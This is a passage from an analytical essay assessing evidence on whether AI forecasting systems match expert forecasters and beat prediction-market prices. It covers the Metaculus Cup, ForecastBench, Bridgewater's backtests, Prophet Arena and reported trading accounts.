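The spring 2026 Cup had about fifty questions, such as who would win Nepal's elections. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the summer Cup's leaderboard for 20 August, when bots held five of the top ten places. A bot called laertes had 661 points, two people had 621 and 588, and the bots cassi and manticAI had 557 and 533. AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), no AI had won the Cup before.

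Luck can strongly affect scores over fifty questions. In Metaculus' spring contest, the gap between the bot team and the Pro team varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the gap between two equally good entrants in the Cup varies as much, chance alone will typically separate their totals by 18 × √50, or about 130 points. The August gap between first and fifth place was 128. The estimate is rough because the 18 comes from another contest, and individuals probably differ from one another more than two teams' medians do.

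If the ten leaders in August, five bots and five people, were equally skilled, bots would take first place in half of such Cups and both of the top two places in 22%. The summer result is therefore good evidence that the best bots rank among the best human entrants, but weak evidence that they are better.

A stronger sign of skill is that the same bots keep doing well, since lucky entrants would be unlikely to repeat their success on different questions. Laertes and manticAI both earned places on the bot team in Metaculus' spring tournament, and cassi came sixth among the bots on the full set of questions.

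De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he compares the Cup to an exhibition match. He attributes their progress to how much research they can do. Few people would do the same research for a share of $5,000, but Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's PDFs for one Cup question and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another.

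The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, so it has no result yet.

### Market Pulse

Metaculus also runs Market Pulse, a contest limited to financial questions. Bots are eligible for its $7,500 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026). Entrants forecast groups of related numbers and keep updating their forecasts while the questions are open, which the main bot tournaments do not require. Metaculus does not appear to have published a comparison of bots and people in this contest.

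Even a clear win for the bots in a live tournament would be hard to interpret, because a bot could win by reading market prices well without being able to improve on them. Suppose a question asks where the S&P 500 will close in two weeks. Options on the index pay off according to where it ends up, so their prices imply a probability for every range of values. An entrant who copied those probabilities would probably beat most people who relied on their own judgment.

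### ForecastBench

The best-known claim of parity with experts comes from ForecastBench, which uses dataset questions and market questions. Software writes the dataset questions from templates, using sources such as economic statistics, Wikipedia, records of armed conflict and Yahoo! Finance. A typical one asks whether a company's shares will close higher on a given date than they do now. If the stock market is efficient, nobody can do much better than 50% on such a question, so it adds noise without separating good forecasters from bad ones. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

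The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and today's AI systems answer different ones, so the institute has to adjust the Brier scores for difficulty. The usual way is to treat each score as the sum of the forecaster's skill, the question's difficulty and chance, and to use forecasters who answered both sets to estimate the difference in difficulty.

Suppose superforecasters scored 0.08 on the 2024 questions and an older model scored 0.12. On the 2026 questions, the older model scored 0.14 and a new AI system scored 0.10. The superforecasters and the new system each beat the older model by 0.04, so the adjustment rates them equal, although they never answered any of the same questions.

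The calculation assumes that the older model forecasts as well in 2026 as it did in 2024. If its knowledge is out of date, it will do worse on the new questions even when they are no harder. The adjustment will then overestimate their difficulty and give the new AI system too much credit. Linking the two years through a series of newer models reduces this problem, but each link adds some error.

Readers can compare systems' index scores on a single day's leaderboard, but not a score from March with one from July. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score had not changed. The index fell because the institute had rescaled it against a reference value that rose by 37%.

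### The parity claim

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best models by a modest margin. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top AI system, from Cassi AI, searches for news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models.

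The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters' median. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of the four was significantly less accurate at the usual 5% level.

Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. A p-value of 0.14 means a system scored about 1.1 standard errors behind the superforecasters, and Cassi's p-value of 0.41 means it scored about 0.2 behind. The data are compatible with exact equality, but for the xAI and Google systems they fit a modest shortfall slightly better. The institute's statement that its results were more consistent with parity than with AI outperformance is fair.

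The evidence differs between the two kinds of questions. Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions and lists systems about ten days after they enter. The institute thinks language models may have an advantage on these questions because much of the work is looking up data and calculating how often similar things have happened.

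On market questions, which more often concern one-off events, Cassi's system was the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters. An anonymous entry also ranked above them. However, forecasters see a market price for these questions, so a system can do well by staying close to that price.

### A human benchmark from 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares AI systems that improve every month with human forecasts collected in July 2024. Good Judgment's superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, but those in that round worked largely alone and rarely updated. *Not So Fast* cites randomised trials in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

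Warren Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, adds that the institute confirmed to Good Judgment that the newer models and the superforecasters had forecast none of the same questions. He asks for a contest with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules for both sides. Good Judgment has invited the leading AI companies to such a contest, and he says none has responded.

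Good Judgment has a commercial interest in whether AI can match its superforecasters, because a cheap system that did so would threaten its business. It owns the trademark on "superforecaster" and is building its own AI forecasting tools.

Its central point still holds. The institute warns that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time. The complaint that the superforecasters worked alone is weaker than it sounds, because the institute compares AI systems with the median of many superforecasters, which already cancels much of their individual error, though it lacks the benefit of discussion.

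Good Judgment also complains that some market questions are really data questions. One asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which anyone can study with climate statistics. That would weaken the institute's case that market questions test human-like judgment, though Good Judgment gives only two examples.

In the same post, Good Judgment says Metaculus' Pros beat language models "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. The table above supports this for three of the four seasons to mid-2025, but not for 2026. Hatch does not accept Metaculus' Pros as a substitute for superforecasters. Good Judgment considers people for superforecaster certification only after they have answered at least 100 questions on its public site. The Pros' near-tie with the bots therefore doesn't show how superforecasters would do today.

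The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No results seem to be public as of early December.

### Experts, crowds and prices

These contests give good support to the claim that AI matches expert forecasters. The evidence is strongest for a team of the best bots on questions that resolve within months. It is weaker for a single system, since individual Pros still led the summer table, and the comparison with superforecasters depends on the bridge from 2024.

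Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Cup. The evidence supports "equal" much better than "beat". He also notes that nobody knows how far this success extends to other kinds of questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

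Support for the claim that AI beats crowds is more indirect. Most of the Cup's entrants are individuals, and beating an individual is easier than beating the crowd's combined forecast. Metaculus' Community Prediction has ranked in the top ten of the site's overall leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016, so the crowd forecast itself might earn roughly a top-ten place in a contest. A bot that finishes first has probably matched the crowd, but one season is not enough to show that it is better.

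The contests do not test the claim that AI beats market prices, and the evidence that the experts beat prices is weak. Good Judgment calculated an average Brier score of 0.086 for its superforecasters on the 16 Senate races of November 2026, against 0.101 for Polymarket. But races decided on one election night amount to only a few independent questions, and the company chose to publish the comparison. On ForecastBench, none of the 527 forecasters has demonstrably beaten the price.

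These contests may also not attract the strongest traders an AI system would face on an exchange. Someone who can reliably correct prices in a large market has little reason to compete all summer for a share of $5,000.

Matching expert forecasters is also becoming easy. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in Metaculus' spring tournament, mostly with commercial models that anyone can rent. Traders can build the same systems, so beating the experts will become weaker evidence that a system can beat the market price.

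Contest organisers could test for that directly with little effort. Whenever a question matches a contract on an exchange, they could record the contract's price when the question closes and score it alongside the contestants' forecasts.

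## Comparisons with market prices on the same questions

Several research groups have scored AI systems against the prices of matching contracts, and their data allow two tests of semi-strong efficiency. The first is whether the system's forecasts have a better Brier score than the prices at the same moment. The second is whether a mix of forecast and price is more accurate than the price alone, which would mean the forecasts add information to the price.

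### How much weight a forecast deserves

Let *q* be the price, *f* the system's forecast and *y* the outcome, 1 or 0. A researcher can combine the first two as

mix = (1 − *w*) × *q* + *w* × *f*

and find the weight *w* that gives the mix the best Brier score over many resolved questions. That weight is

*w* = E((*y* − *q*)(*f* − *q*)) ÷ E((*f* − *q*)²).

The weight *w* is the share of the gap between the system's forecast and the market price that turns out, on average, to be justified. If a contract costs 60 cents, the system forecasts 75% and *w* is one third, the best estimate of the probability is 65%.

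The weight also connects the two tests. Let *D* be the mean squared gap between forecast and price. Then

*w* = ½ − (system's Brier score − price's Brier score) ÷ 2*D*.

If the market is efficient, the system scores worse than the price by *D*, so *w* is zero. If the two scores are equal, *w* is one half, and the system scores better than the price only when *w* is above one half. A system with a weight between zero and one half scores worse than the price on the first test but still contradicts semi-strong efficiency, because its forecasts contain information that the price does not reflect. The best mix improves on the price's Brier score by *w*² × *D*.

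A system that copies the price has a *D* of zero and no weight at all. Its tie with the market is uninformative.

### Bridgewater's 322 markets

The hedge fund Bridgewater ran both tests in its November 2025 report, *AIA Forecaster*. In its system, ten copies of OpenAI's o3 language model search the news independently, and each returns a probability. A supervising model then runs more searches to settle their disagreements, and it replaces the average of the ten only if it is highly confident in its own figure. A calibration step then multiplies the log odds by about 1.73, because the models' probabilities tend to be too close to 50%.

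Bridgewater's researchers ran their main test on 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025, leaving out any that had been open for less than a week or had traded fewer than 5,000 contracts. They call these markets liquid, but 5,000 contracts pay out at most $5,000, so some were small. The system forecast each market as of five dates, for 1,610 questions in all.

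The table also includes two smaller tests, one on 76 questions from ForecastBench and one on live markets. The two weights come from a regression that requires them to be positive and add up to one.

| Test | Questions | Price | System | Weight on the system | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 liquid markets | 1,610 | 0.1106 | 0.1258 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.106 |
| ForecastBench market questions | 76 | 0.0965 | 0.0753 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.079 |
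| Live markets, August 2025 | 64 | 0.1111 | 0.1002 | – | – |

On the 1,610 questions, the system scored 0.015 worse than the price, and the mix scored better than either. The formula for the weight implies that the system's forecasts were typically about 21 points from the price (*D* ≈ 0.045). An efficient price would have beaten forecasts that far away by 0.045, three times the actual margin. The best estimate was about a third of the way from the price to the system's forecast, or 7 points from the price in a typical case. That is more than the 2.7 cents it costs to buy a 60-cent contract on Kalshi with a 2-cent spread. But the researchers compared forecasts with quoted prices and simulated no trades, so the result is evidence against the strict version of efficiency but only weak evidence against Jensen's.

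The evidence is weaker than it would be from 1,610 independent questions, because the five questions about each market share one outcome. The researchers calculated their p-values by resampling single questions, not whole markets. If they calculated the interval for the system's weight in the same way, and the five questions behaved like one, the true interval would be about 2.2 times as wide and would include zero. The reported intervals are also slightly inconsistent. The system's weight and the price's weight add up to one, so the price's upper limit of 0.80 implies a lower limit of 0.20 for the system, not the reported 0.12.

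The choice of markets may also have made the prices look less accurate than they were. Suppose a contract on whether a minister will resign by December costs 20 cents. If she resigns in April, the contract pays out and enters the sample, but if she stays, it is still open in late May and is left out. Every such contract in the sample therefore paid out, even if 20 cents was the right price. A system that tends to forecast above the price on these contracts would get a positive weight even if the market were perfectly efficient. Bridgewater's researchers hid the resolution dates from the system, which stops it from deducing the answer but does not remove this bias.

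### The leakage audit

The test on the 322 markets was also a backtest, so the system could have seen some of the answers. The training data for o3 ended before 2025, so the main risk is that search results revealed them. In one search limited to news from before 21 July 2024, the search tool returned a share price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page.

Bridgewater's researchers used a language model to screen 4,411 search responses for any that seemed to reveal later events. It flagged 236, or 5.35%. They then checked 502 responses by hand and found leaks in 16 of the 81 that the model had flagged and 9 of the 421 that it had not. From these figures they estimated that 1.65% of all responses contained leaks.

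That estimate is probably too low. Flagged responses made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5% of the full set, so the sample overstates how well the model caught leaks. Applying the two error rates separately gives about 47 leaks among the 236 flagged responses and about 89 among the other 4,175, or 3.1% of the total.

The researchers also measured how much the leaks mattered. Without the supervisor and the calibration step, the system scored 0.1159 on ForecastBench questions. Dropping every flagged response changed the score to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags changed it to 0.1166. Both changes are tiny, but they were measured on the ForecastBench questions, not on the 322 markets that produced the weight of a third.

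One other model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.1076 on those markets, which was better than the market price. But the audit found leaked information in 17% of its searches, affecting 57% of the questions, and the researchers rejected the result as illusory.

By a rough calculation, the main system would have to see the full answer to about 13% of the questions to get a weight of one third if the price were efficient and leaks were its only advantage. A 3% leak rate per search is probably too low for that, since many leaks only hint at the answer, but leaks could account for part of the weight.

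### A live week in August

To rule out leaks, Bridgewater's researchers also tested the system on markets that were still open. Each night from 15 to 21 August 2025, they drew 250 markets at random from about 1,500 and had the system forecast them without seeing the prices. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. On those, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111. With so few markets, luck could easily explain the difference.

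The researchers did not calculate a weight for this test, but they compared the system's forecasts with the prices of 1,750 markets that were still open. The mean squared gap was 0.0522, so the system was typically about 23 percentage points from the price. If the gap was similar on the 64 closed markets, the weight on the system was about 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.2. That would be good evidence against semi-strong efficiency, and a leak could not explain it. But 64 markets that closed within days of one another are unlikely to be independent, and the sample again overrepresents events that happened before their deadlines.

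Most of the system's accuracy came from its research. Without search it scored 0.3609 on the same 64 markets, much worse than always answering 50%. This fits the backtest by Douven, in which models without search did far worse than the price. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports a similar result for 54 questions linked to Polymarket contracts, with prices recorded about a minute before the models' information cutoff. Every model did worse than the price without retrieval, but with full retrieval six models finished close to it, some slightly ahead and some slightly behind. The largest lead was equivalent to about 0.02 in Brier score, which chance could easily produce on 54 questions.

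### 527 entries against the price

ForecastBench has far more data. In a reanalysis published in August 2026, the pseudonymous writer Dominus used 423,396 resolved forecasts on its market questions. For each question, the benchmark subtracts the price's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative average means that the forecaster was more accurate than the price. Dominus took the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved questions and estimated the uncertainty of each average by resampling the entry's questions 2,000 times.

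After a correction that keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 5%, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price, and none was significantly better. The two that came closest were Cassi AI's system, which averaged −0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median, which averaged −0.0173 (p = 0.017). With 527 tests, the smallest p-value has to be about 0.0001 or lower to remain significant after the correction.

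Dominus argues that these two results should be read without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the reanalysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start as its expert comparison. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out its system for ranking above the superforecasters on these same market questions. Testing a leaderboard's top entry on the data that put it there makes luck look like skill. The superforecasters' result covers only 57 resolved questions from a single round in July 2024.

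Readers know nothing of Dominus's credentials, so they have to judge the analysis by its method. The code is public, and the Forecasting Research Institute's documents support the main steps. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty of market questions and that the price shown to forecasters is typically ten days old. The leaderboard reports a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − √score). *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, published by the institute, explains that this rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged. From the adjusted score, Dominus calculates an index of 75.58 for the superforecasters, and the leaderboard shows 75.6. The claim that scoring uses the price on the day forecasts are due comes from the benchmark's code, and Dominus reports that the institute confirmed the reasoning behind it.

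The reanalysis includes only the first of the two tests. Most of the 442 losing entries may add no information to the price, but some could have a weight between zero and one half, as Bridgewater's system did on its 322 markets. Anyone with the forecasts and prices could calculate the weights.

ForecastBench's "market" questions are also a weak test of market efficiency, because Polymarket is the only one of their four sources where people trade real money. A forecaster that beats this mixture has partly beaten crowds that don't trade real money, which is consistent with market efficiency. The same applies to Bridgewater's lead on 76 ForecastBench questions.

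### Prices that are ten days old

Entrants on ForecastBench see the market price from the day the institute compiled the questions, ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus compared that price with the price on the due date for 3,175 resolved questions. The older price had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the later one had 0.0767.

A system could therefore beat the price it was shown by 0.0076 just by looking up the current price. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would achieve the same improvement if the price were typically off by 9 points. Beating a stale price shows that a forecaster has newer information, better judgment or both, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. As with leaked news, it isn't evidence against market efficiency.

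This helps to explain Bridgewater's result on the 76 questions. The system was shown the price and scored 0.0753, against 0.0965 for the price alone. That price was apparently the one ForecastBench supplies, while the system could search for news up to 21 July 2024, the day forecasts were due. If a fresh price would have scored 0.0076 better, as it did on Dominus's larger set, about a third of the system's lead came from the ten-day gap. The remaining 0.014 could be skill or, with only 76 questions, luck. When the researchers withheld the price, the system scored 0.085, still better than the old price.

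ForecastBench scores entrants against a newer price than the one in the prompt, so an entrant who copies the prompt's price averages slightly above zero, meaning slightly less accurate than the newer price. Dominus puts this copier's score at 70.93 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50. Three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than the copier. The institute's own test models averaged 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse on average than if they had copied it.

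Some models nearly repeat the market price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Among the top 30 entries on the current leaderboard, one had 67% of its forecasts within half a point of the price. Dominus cautions that a close match does not prove copying, because outside entrants do not publish their prompts and a good forecaster will often agree with a good price.

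About half of these questions had a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for disagreement. The average entry did best relative to the price when the price was closest to 50%. Those questions are a sensible place for a trader to start looking for errors, although the average entry's score is a poor guide to what the best can do.

### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena, a benchmark run by researchers at the University of Chicago and elsewhere, avoids the problem of old prices by showing models the latest ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 Kalshi events that resolved before 11 October 2025. Every model received the same news, gathered by another model. The table shows five of the models. Its last column gives the average payout from betting one dollar on every contract, on whichever side was better value according to the forecast.

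| Forecaster | Brier score | Payout per dollar bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.94 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.90 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.81 |

GPT-5 scored 0.003 better than the market price, but the uncertainty in each score is about 0.006. GPT-5 was also given the price. In an experiment on 100 of the events, models given only market data did nearly as well as models also given news. The main scores therefore mostly measure how well a model uses the price, and most models would have scored better by repeating it.

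All five models lost money. They were usually less confident than the market, so they gave unlikely outcomes a higher probability than the market price implied. A rule that bets on the best apparent value would therefore buy many long shots. Long shots have been very poor purchases on Kalshi, though Yang and colleagues did not single them out as the cause of the losses. The rule also puts as much money on the least reliable forecasts as on the best, and a dollar buys 50 contracts at 2 cents each.

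Several models were more accurate than the market price far ahead of an event, but the price became more accurate than the models as the outcome approached, because traders absorb breaking news faster. Yang and colleagues left out forecasts from the last three hours for this reason. The models' lead at longer horizons fits Maresca's argument about waiting costs, since traders have less reason to correct prices when their money is tied up for longer. It may also reflect thin trading, because the 1,367 events contained 72,136 contracts, about 53 per event, and many of those would have attracted few traders.

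About three quarters of the events were in sports, where nobody seems able to forecast much better than the market price. Newer models did better in the 2026 tests by Gu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers.

### Federal Reserve decisions

Contracts and futures on US interest rates are among the deepest markets that an AI forecaster could try to beat. In July 2026 the Financial Times used a backtest with controls against leakage to compare an AI system, the market and superforecasters on Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' work, reports that the AI matched the market and that the newspaper concluded the AI could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

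The system's explanations suggest why it matched the market. According to its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it had started from Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that converts futures prices into probabilities of each rate decision. A forecaster that starts from the market price and adjusts it only slightly will closely match the market whether or not the market is efficient. Only the forecasts on which the system disagreed with the market could show whether it had any information beyond the market price.

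The superforecasters do disagree with the market. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports the newspaper's finding that they were 30% more accurate than futures on Federal Reserve decisions in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* reports an update showing that they were also ahead in 2023. A lead that lasts several years in such a large market is some evidence against semi-strong efficiency, and an AI system that matched it would have a stronger claim to outforecasting markets than any system on ForecastBench.

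The samples are very small, though. The Federal Reserve makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the AI's test covered about 14. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put its probability at 100%, the market in the low 90s and the AI below 90%. But the market could have been right about the probability. If the true probability is 92% for each of 14 decisions, a forecaster who always says 100% has about a 31% chance of being right every time, and would then outscore a perfectly efficient market. Futures prices may also include a small premium for insurance against a weak economy, in which case part of the superforecasters' lead would reflect that premium rather than market inefficiency, which is the joint hypothesis problem again.

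### Words on earnings calls

One might expect language models to do well in Kalshi's mention markets, which pay if a particular word comes up in a speech or meeting. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested GPT-5.1 on 856 contracts about companies' earnings calls between April and December 2025. One contract paid out because Apple's managers said "streaming" on the July call. It had cost 36 cents a week earlier.

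Kim and colleagues took every price seven days before the call and varied what the model could read. One of the researchers works for Kalshi.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with no documents | 0.2635 |
| Model with recent news | 0.2372 |
| Model with the previous call's transcript | 0.2038 |
| Model with both | 0.1991 |
| Model with both and the price | 0.1674 |
| The same, told to treat the price as a starting point | 0.1470 |
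| Price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% price, 30% the previous forecast but one | 0.1392 |

The last row is a mix of the price and the forecast from the model that treated the price as a starting point. If the price is 45% and that model's forecast is 80%, the mix is 55.5%. Kim and colleagues chose the 30% weight using a separate part of the data, and it is close to the weight that Bridgewater's system received. Otherwise, as usual, the model became more accurate with each document it read, and more accurate still when given the price, but never as accurate as the price itself.

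The mix beats the price by only 0.0010, which would be about one standard error if all 856 contracts were independent. But the contracts come from 70 calls, and a manager who talks about tariffs may settle several at once, so they are not independent. The paper also gives two scores for the price, 0.1402 in its tables and 0.1441 in one passage of the text.

The model's forecast and the market price fell on opposite sides of 50% on 70 contracts, and the price was closer to the outcome on 42 of them. The model was closer more often than the price only when the price was between 50% and 70%, by 22 contracts to 16, a margin that could easily be due to luck. On the 14 contracts where the price was above 70% and the model's forecast was below 50%, the model was closer once.

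Even if the mix's advantage is real, it would be hard to trade on. The scores imply that the model's forecast was typically about 12 points from the price, so giving it a 30% weight typically moves the estimate less than 4 points from the price. Buying a 60-cent contract on Kalshi with a 2-cent spread costs 2.7 cents above the midpoint, which would leave about a cent of profit per contract. With a 5-cent spread, the trade would lose money.

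## Records of trading with real money

Jensen defined market efficiency in terms of profits after all costs, so a trading account is the most direct test of a claim to beat a market. A trader has to find sellers, pay the spread and the fees, and compete with people who may know more than she does, and a benchmark can leave out all of these.

A trading profit can come from something other than good forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, object that profit mixes accuracy with market timing, position sizes and appetite for risk. In *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), FutureSearch adds that profit also depends on fees, liquidity and the chance that the person on the other side of the trade has private information.

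Losses also tend to stay private, because a developer whose bot loses $500 can switch it off without telling anyone. One exception is *strategy deep-dive*, in which the pseudonymous blogger falsifylab describes a Polymarket bot. The bot bought contracts when trading suddenly jumped and most orders went one way, hoping to sell after a small rise. It did well in backtests, but with real money it won 34 of 104 trades and lost $239, ending with $4,270.

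The blogger reports that the bot gained 58 cents for every dollar it lost, which implies an average win of about $9.70 and an average loss of about $8.10. It needed to win 46% of its trades to break even at those sizes, but it won 33%. That gap is too large to be ordinary bad luck, so costs or better-informed traders probably caused the losses. The blogger also reports that the account fell 32% from its peak. Losses of this size could not have produced that fall, so money may have moved in or out of the account.

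### From $35 to $2 million

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander identifies the company behind the Kalshi account as Preseen and gives its gain as "100,000x", but growth from $35 to $2 million is a gain of about 57,000x. That is nearly 16 doublings in seven months, or one every 13 or 14 days.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for an account growing from $35 to $2 million. In an efficient market, leaving aside interest, an account's expected balance never exceeds what its owner put in. Someone who starts with $35 therefore has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of reaching $2 million, because a greater chance would be worth more than $35. This limit applies to every strategy, including betting the whole balance each time, and fees lower it further. If all 1.72 million Polymarket accounts in the study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues had gambled $35 this way, up to about 30 would be expected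 to succeed, but few people gamble this way.

The argument depends on the $35 being the only money deposited. Ten failed accounts of $35 before the successful one would raise the limit only to about 1 in 5,000. But if the founder added $20,000 once the bot seemed to work, the gain was about 100-fold, and luck becomes much more plausible. Kalshi's deposit records would settle this. Alexander believed the founder, but his blog post cites no account statement or audit, so the figure is still the company's own claim.

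While the balance was small, the growth did not require an extraordinary edge. For example, a Kalshi contract might cost 62.7 cents, including the spread and fee, when the event's true probability is 70%. A bot that staked the Kelly share of its balance, about a fifth, on each such contract in turn would need about 930 bets to grow its money 57,000-fold. That is four or five bets a day for seven months, and Alexander describes AI systems that bet on hundreds of markets a week.

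The last doubling is much harder. If the bot's money grew at a steady rate, it earned its final $1 million in two weeks. With a profit of 7.3 cents per contract, it would have had to buy 13.7 million contracts for $8.6 million. The risk markets counted in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* had an average of about $1.35 million in trading and a median of only $82,000. If the bot made up a tenth of the trading in each market, it could stake $8,200 in the median one, so it would need more than 1,000 markets of that size in two weeks, or 64 of average size.

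The growth was probably uneven. If the account grew from $250,000 to $2 million in the last three months, it must have doubled every nine or ten days in the first four months. Alternatively, the bot may have made its money in sports, where most of Kalshi's trading takes place, though forecasters there seem to have little room to improve on the price.

The bot may also have needed few forecasts. Someone who buys "yes" and "no" on the same event for a combined 97 cents earns 3.1% without risk. Reinvesting everything in 360 such trades in a row, fewer than two a day, would also turn $35 into $2 million. The size of the gain therefore cannot show whether the bot forecast well, traded quickly or profited from gaps between prices.

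The founder told Alexander that he could not repeat the gain, and blamed a shortage of easy money and new rivals. Multiplying $2 million by 57,000 again would give $114 billion, whereas the crypto investment firm Foresight Ventures estimates a year's trading on all prediction markets at $40–50 billion (Fortune, 2026). His explanation is consistent with an edge that came from many small pricing errors, each worth a few thousand dollars at most. It is also convenient for him, because it explains in advance why nobody will see the result repeated.

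### A stock portfolio on paper

The company that reported beating the stock market by 25% is FutureSearch, which used no real money and describes its portfolio as a paper portfolio in *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* On 5 August 2025, its agents forecast the revenues, margins and payouts of every company in the S&P 500. The portfolio then bought the most undervalued shares and bet against the most overvalued, with the two sides balanced by industry. FutureSearch reports that by May 2026 the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 and an alpha of 21% a year. The 25% that Alexander heard may be a later figure.

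FutureSearch made its forecasts before the returns occurred, so no outcome could leak into them. The portfolio traded only once, so its trading costs were very low, unlike those of the headline strategy that Lopez-Lira and Tang tested. But a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 over about nine months puts the return 2.7 standard errors above zero, which passes the usual threshold of two but not the stricter threshold of three. The result also comes from a single set of bets. If the agents happened to favor, say, fast-growing companies within each industry, balancing by industry would not remove the effect, and FutureSearch doesn't name the risk model it used to calculate alpha.

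In an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Dan Schwarz, the company's chief executive, said the portfolio looked extremely good, but that this showed only how well one method had forecast ten months earlier.

Small market size, the usual reason given for not trading on a good forecast, doesn't apply to the S&P 500. FutureSearch says a full analysis of the index costs it at least $10,000. An alpha of 21% on $10 million would earn $2.1 million a year. Yet the company no longer actively updates the tool, which suggests it doubted that the edge was large and would last.

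Alexander speculates that AI may have a special advantage in finance, partly because Preseen's bot won a round of Metaculus' Market Pulse contest. But in the third-quarter 2026 round, a person led with 1,457 points, and FutureSearch's bot had 1,363.

### FutureSearch on Kalshi

Alexander also heard that FutureSearch had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by margins similar to its lead in stocks. The company's detailed public record is more modest. FutureSearch scans about 3,500 open events on Kalshi and starts with the busiest. A language model then rejects questions on which insiders may know the answer, as well as sports and crypto, where specialists have better data. For each remaining question, six agents search the web. One looks up how often similar events have happened, another looks for expert opinions and the odds on other prediction markets, and two make the cases for "yes" and "no".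 From the results, Gemini gives one probability and Claude gives two, and the forecast is the median of the three. Each question costs about 60 cents.

On 26 February 2026 the system forecast 153 markets. *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes how FutureSearch then simulated spreading $100,000 equally over 24 of them, buying only what sellers were offering at acceptable prices. The simulation could place only about $50,000 and completely filled 8 of the 24 positions. The forecast differed most from the market price on whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets that month. The price was 6% and the forecast was 45%, but the simulation could buy only $60 of contracts.

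The research for all 153 markets cost about $92, so the supply of contracts limited how much FutureSearch could bet. Offers return as other people trade, so a bot that checks every hour could buy more than one that checks once. Even so, Preseen's account might have needed $8.6 million in its last two weeks, about 170 times what FutureSearch could place. If the founder's figures are right, his bot traded far more often, used markets that FutureSearch avoids, or did something other than forecast.

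Seven of the simulated positions show how fragile such a portfolio can be.

| Kalshi contract | Price | Forecast | Simulated bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasmine Crockett wins the Democratic nomination for the Senate in Texas | 30% | 47% | $4,167 on yes |
| James Talarico wins the same nomination | 69% | 63% | $4,167 on no |
| The Texas race is Talarico against Ken Paxton | 62% | 45% | $4,167 on no |
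| The Texas race is Crockett against Paxton | 25% | 32% | $3,153 on yes |
| Ali Khamenei out in 2026 | 56% | 42% | $4,167 on no |
| Khamenei out before July 2026 | 39% | 32% | $3,148 on no |
| The US takes control of part of Greenland before January 2027 | 41% | 10% | $4,167 on no |

The first four are largely one bet on a single primary, and they account for 31% of the money. The forecasts for Crockett and Talarico add up to 110%, but only one of them could win, so at least one forecast was too high by 5 points or more.

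Khamenei was out of office two days later. If Kalshi settled both contracts as "yes", as Polymarket did with its own contracts, the portfolio lost 15% of its invested money within days. Kalshi may have treated the event differently under its rules.

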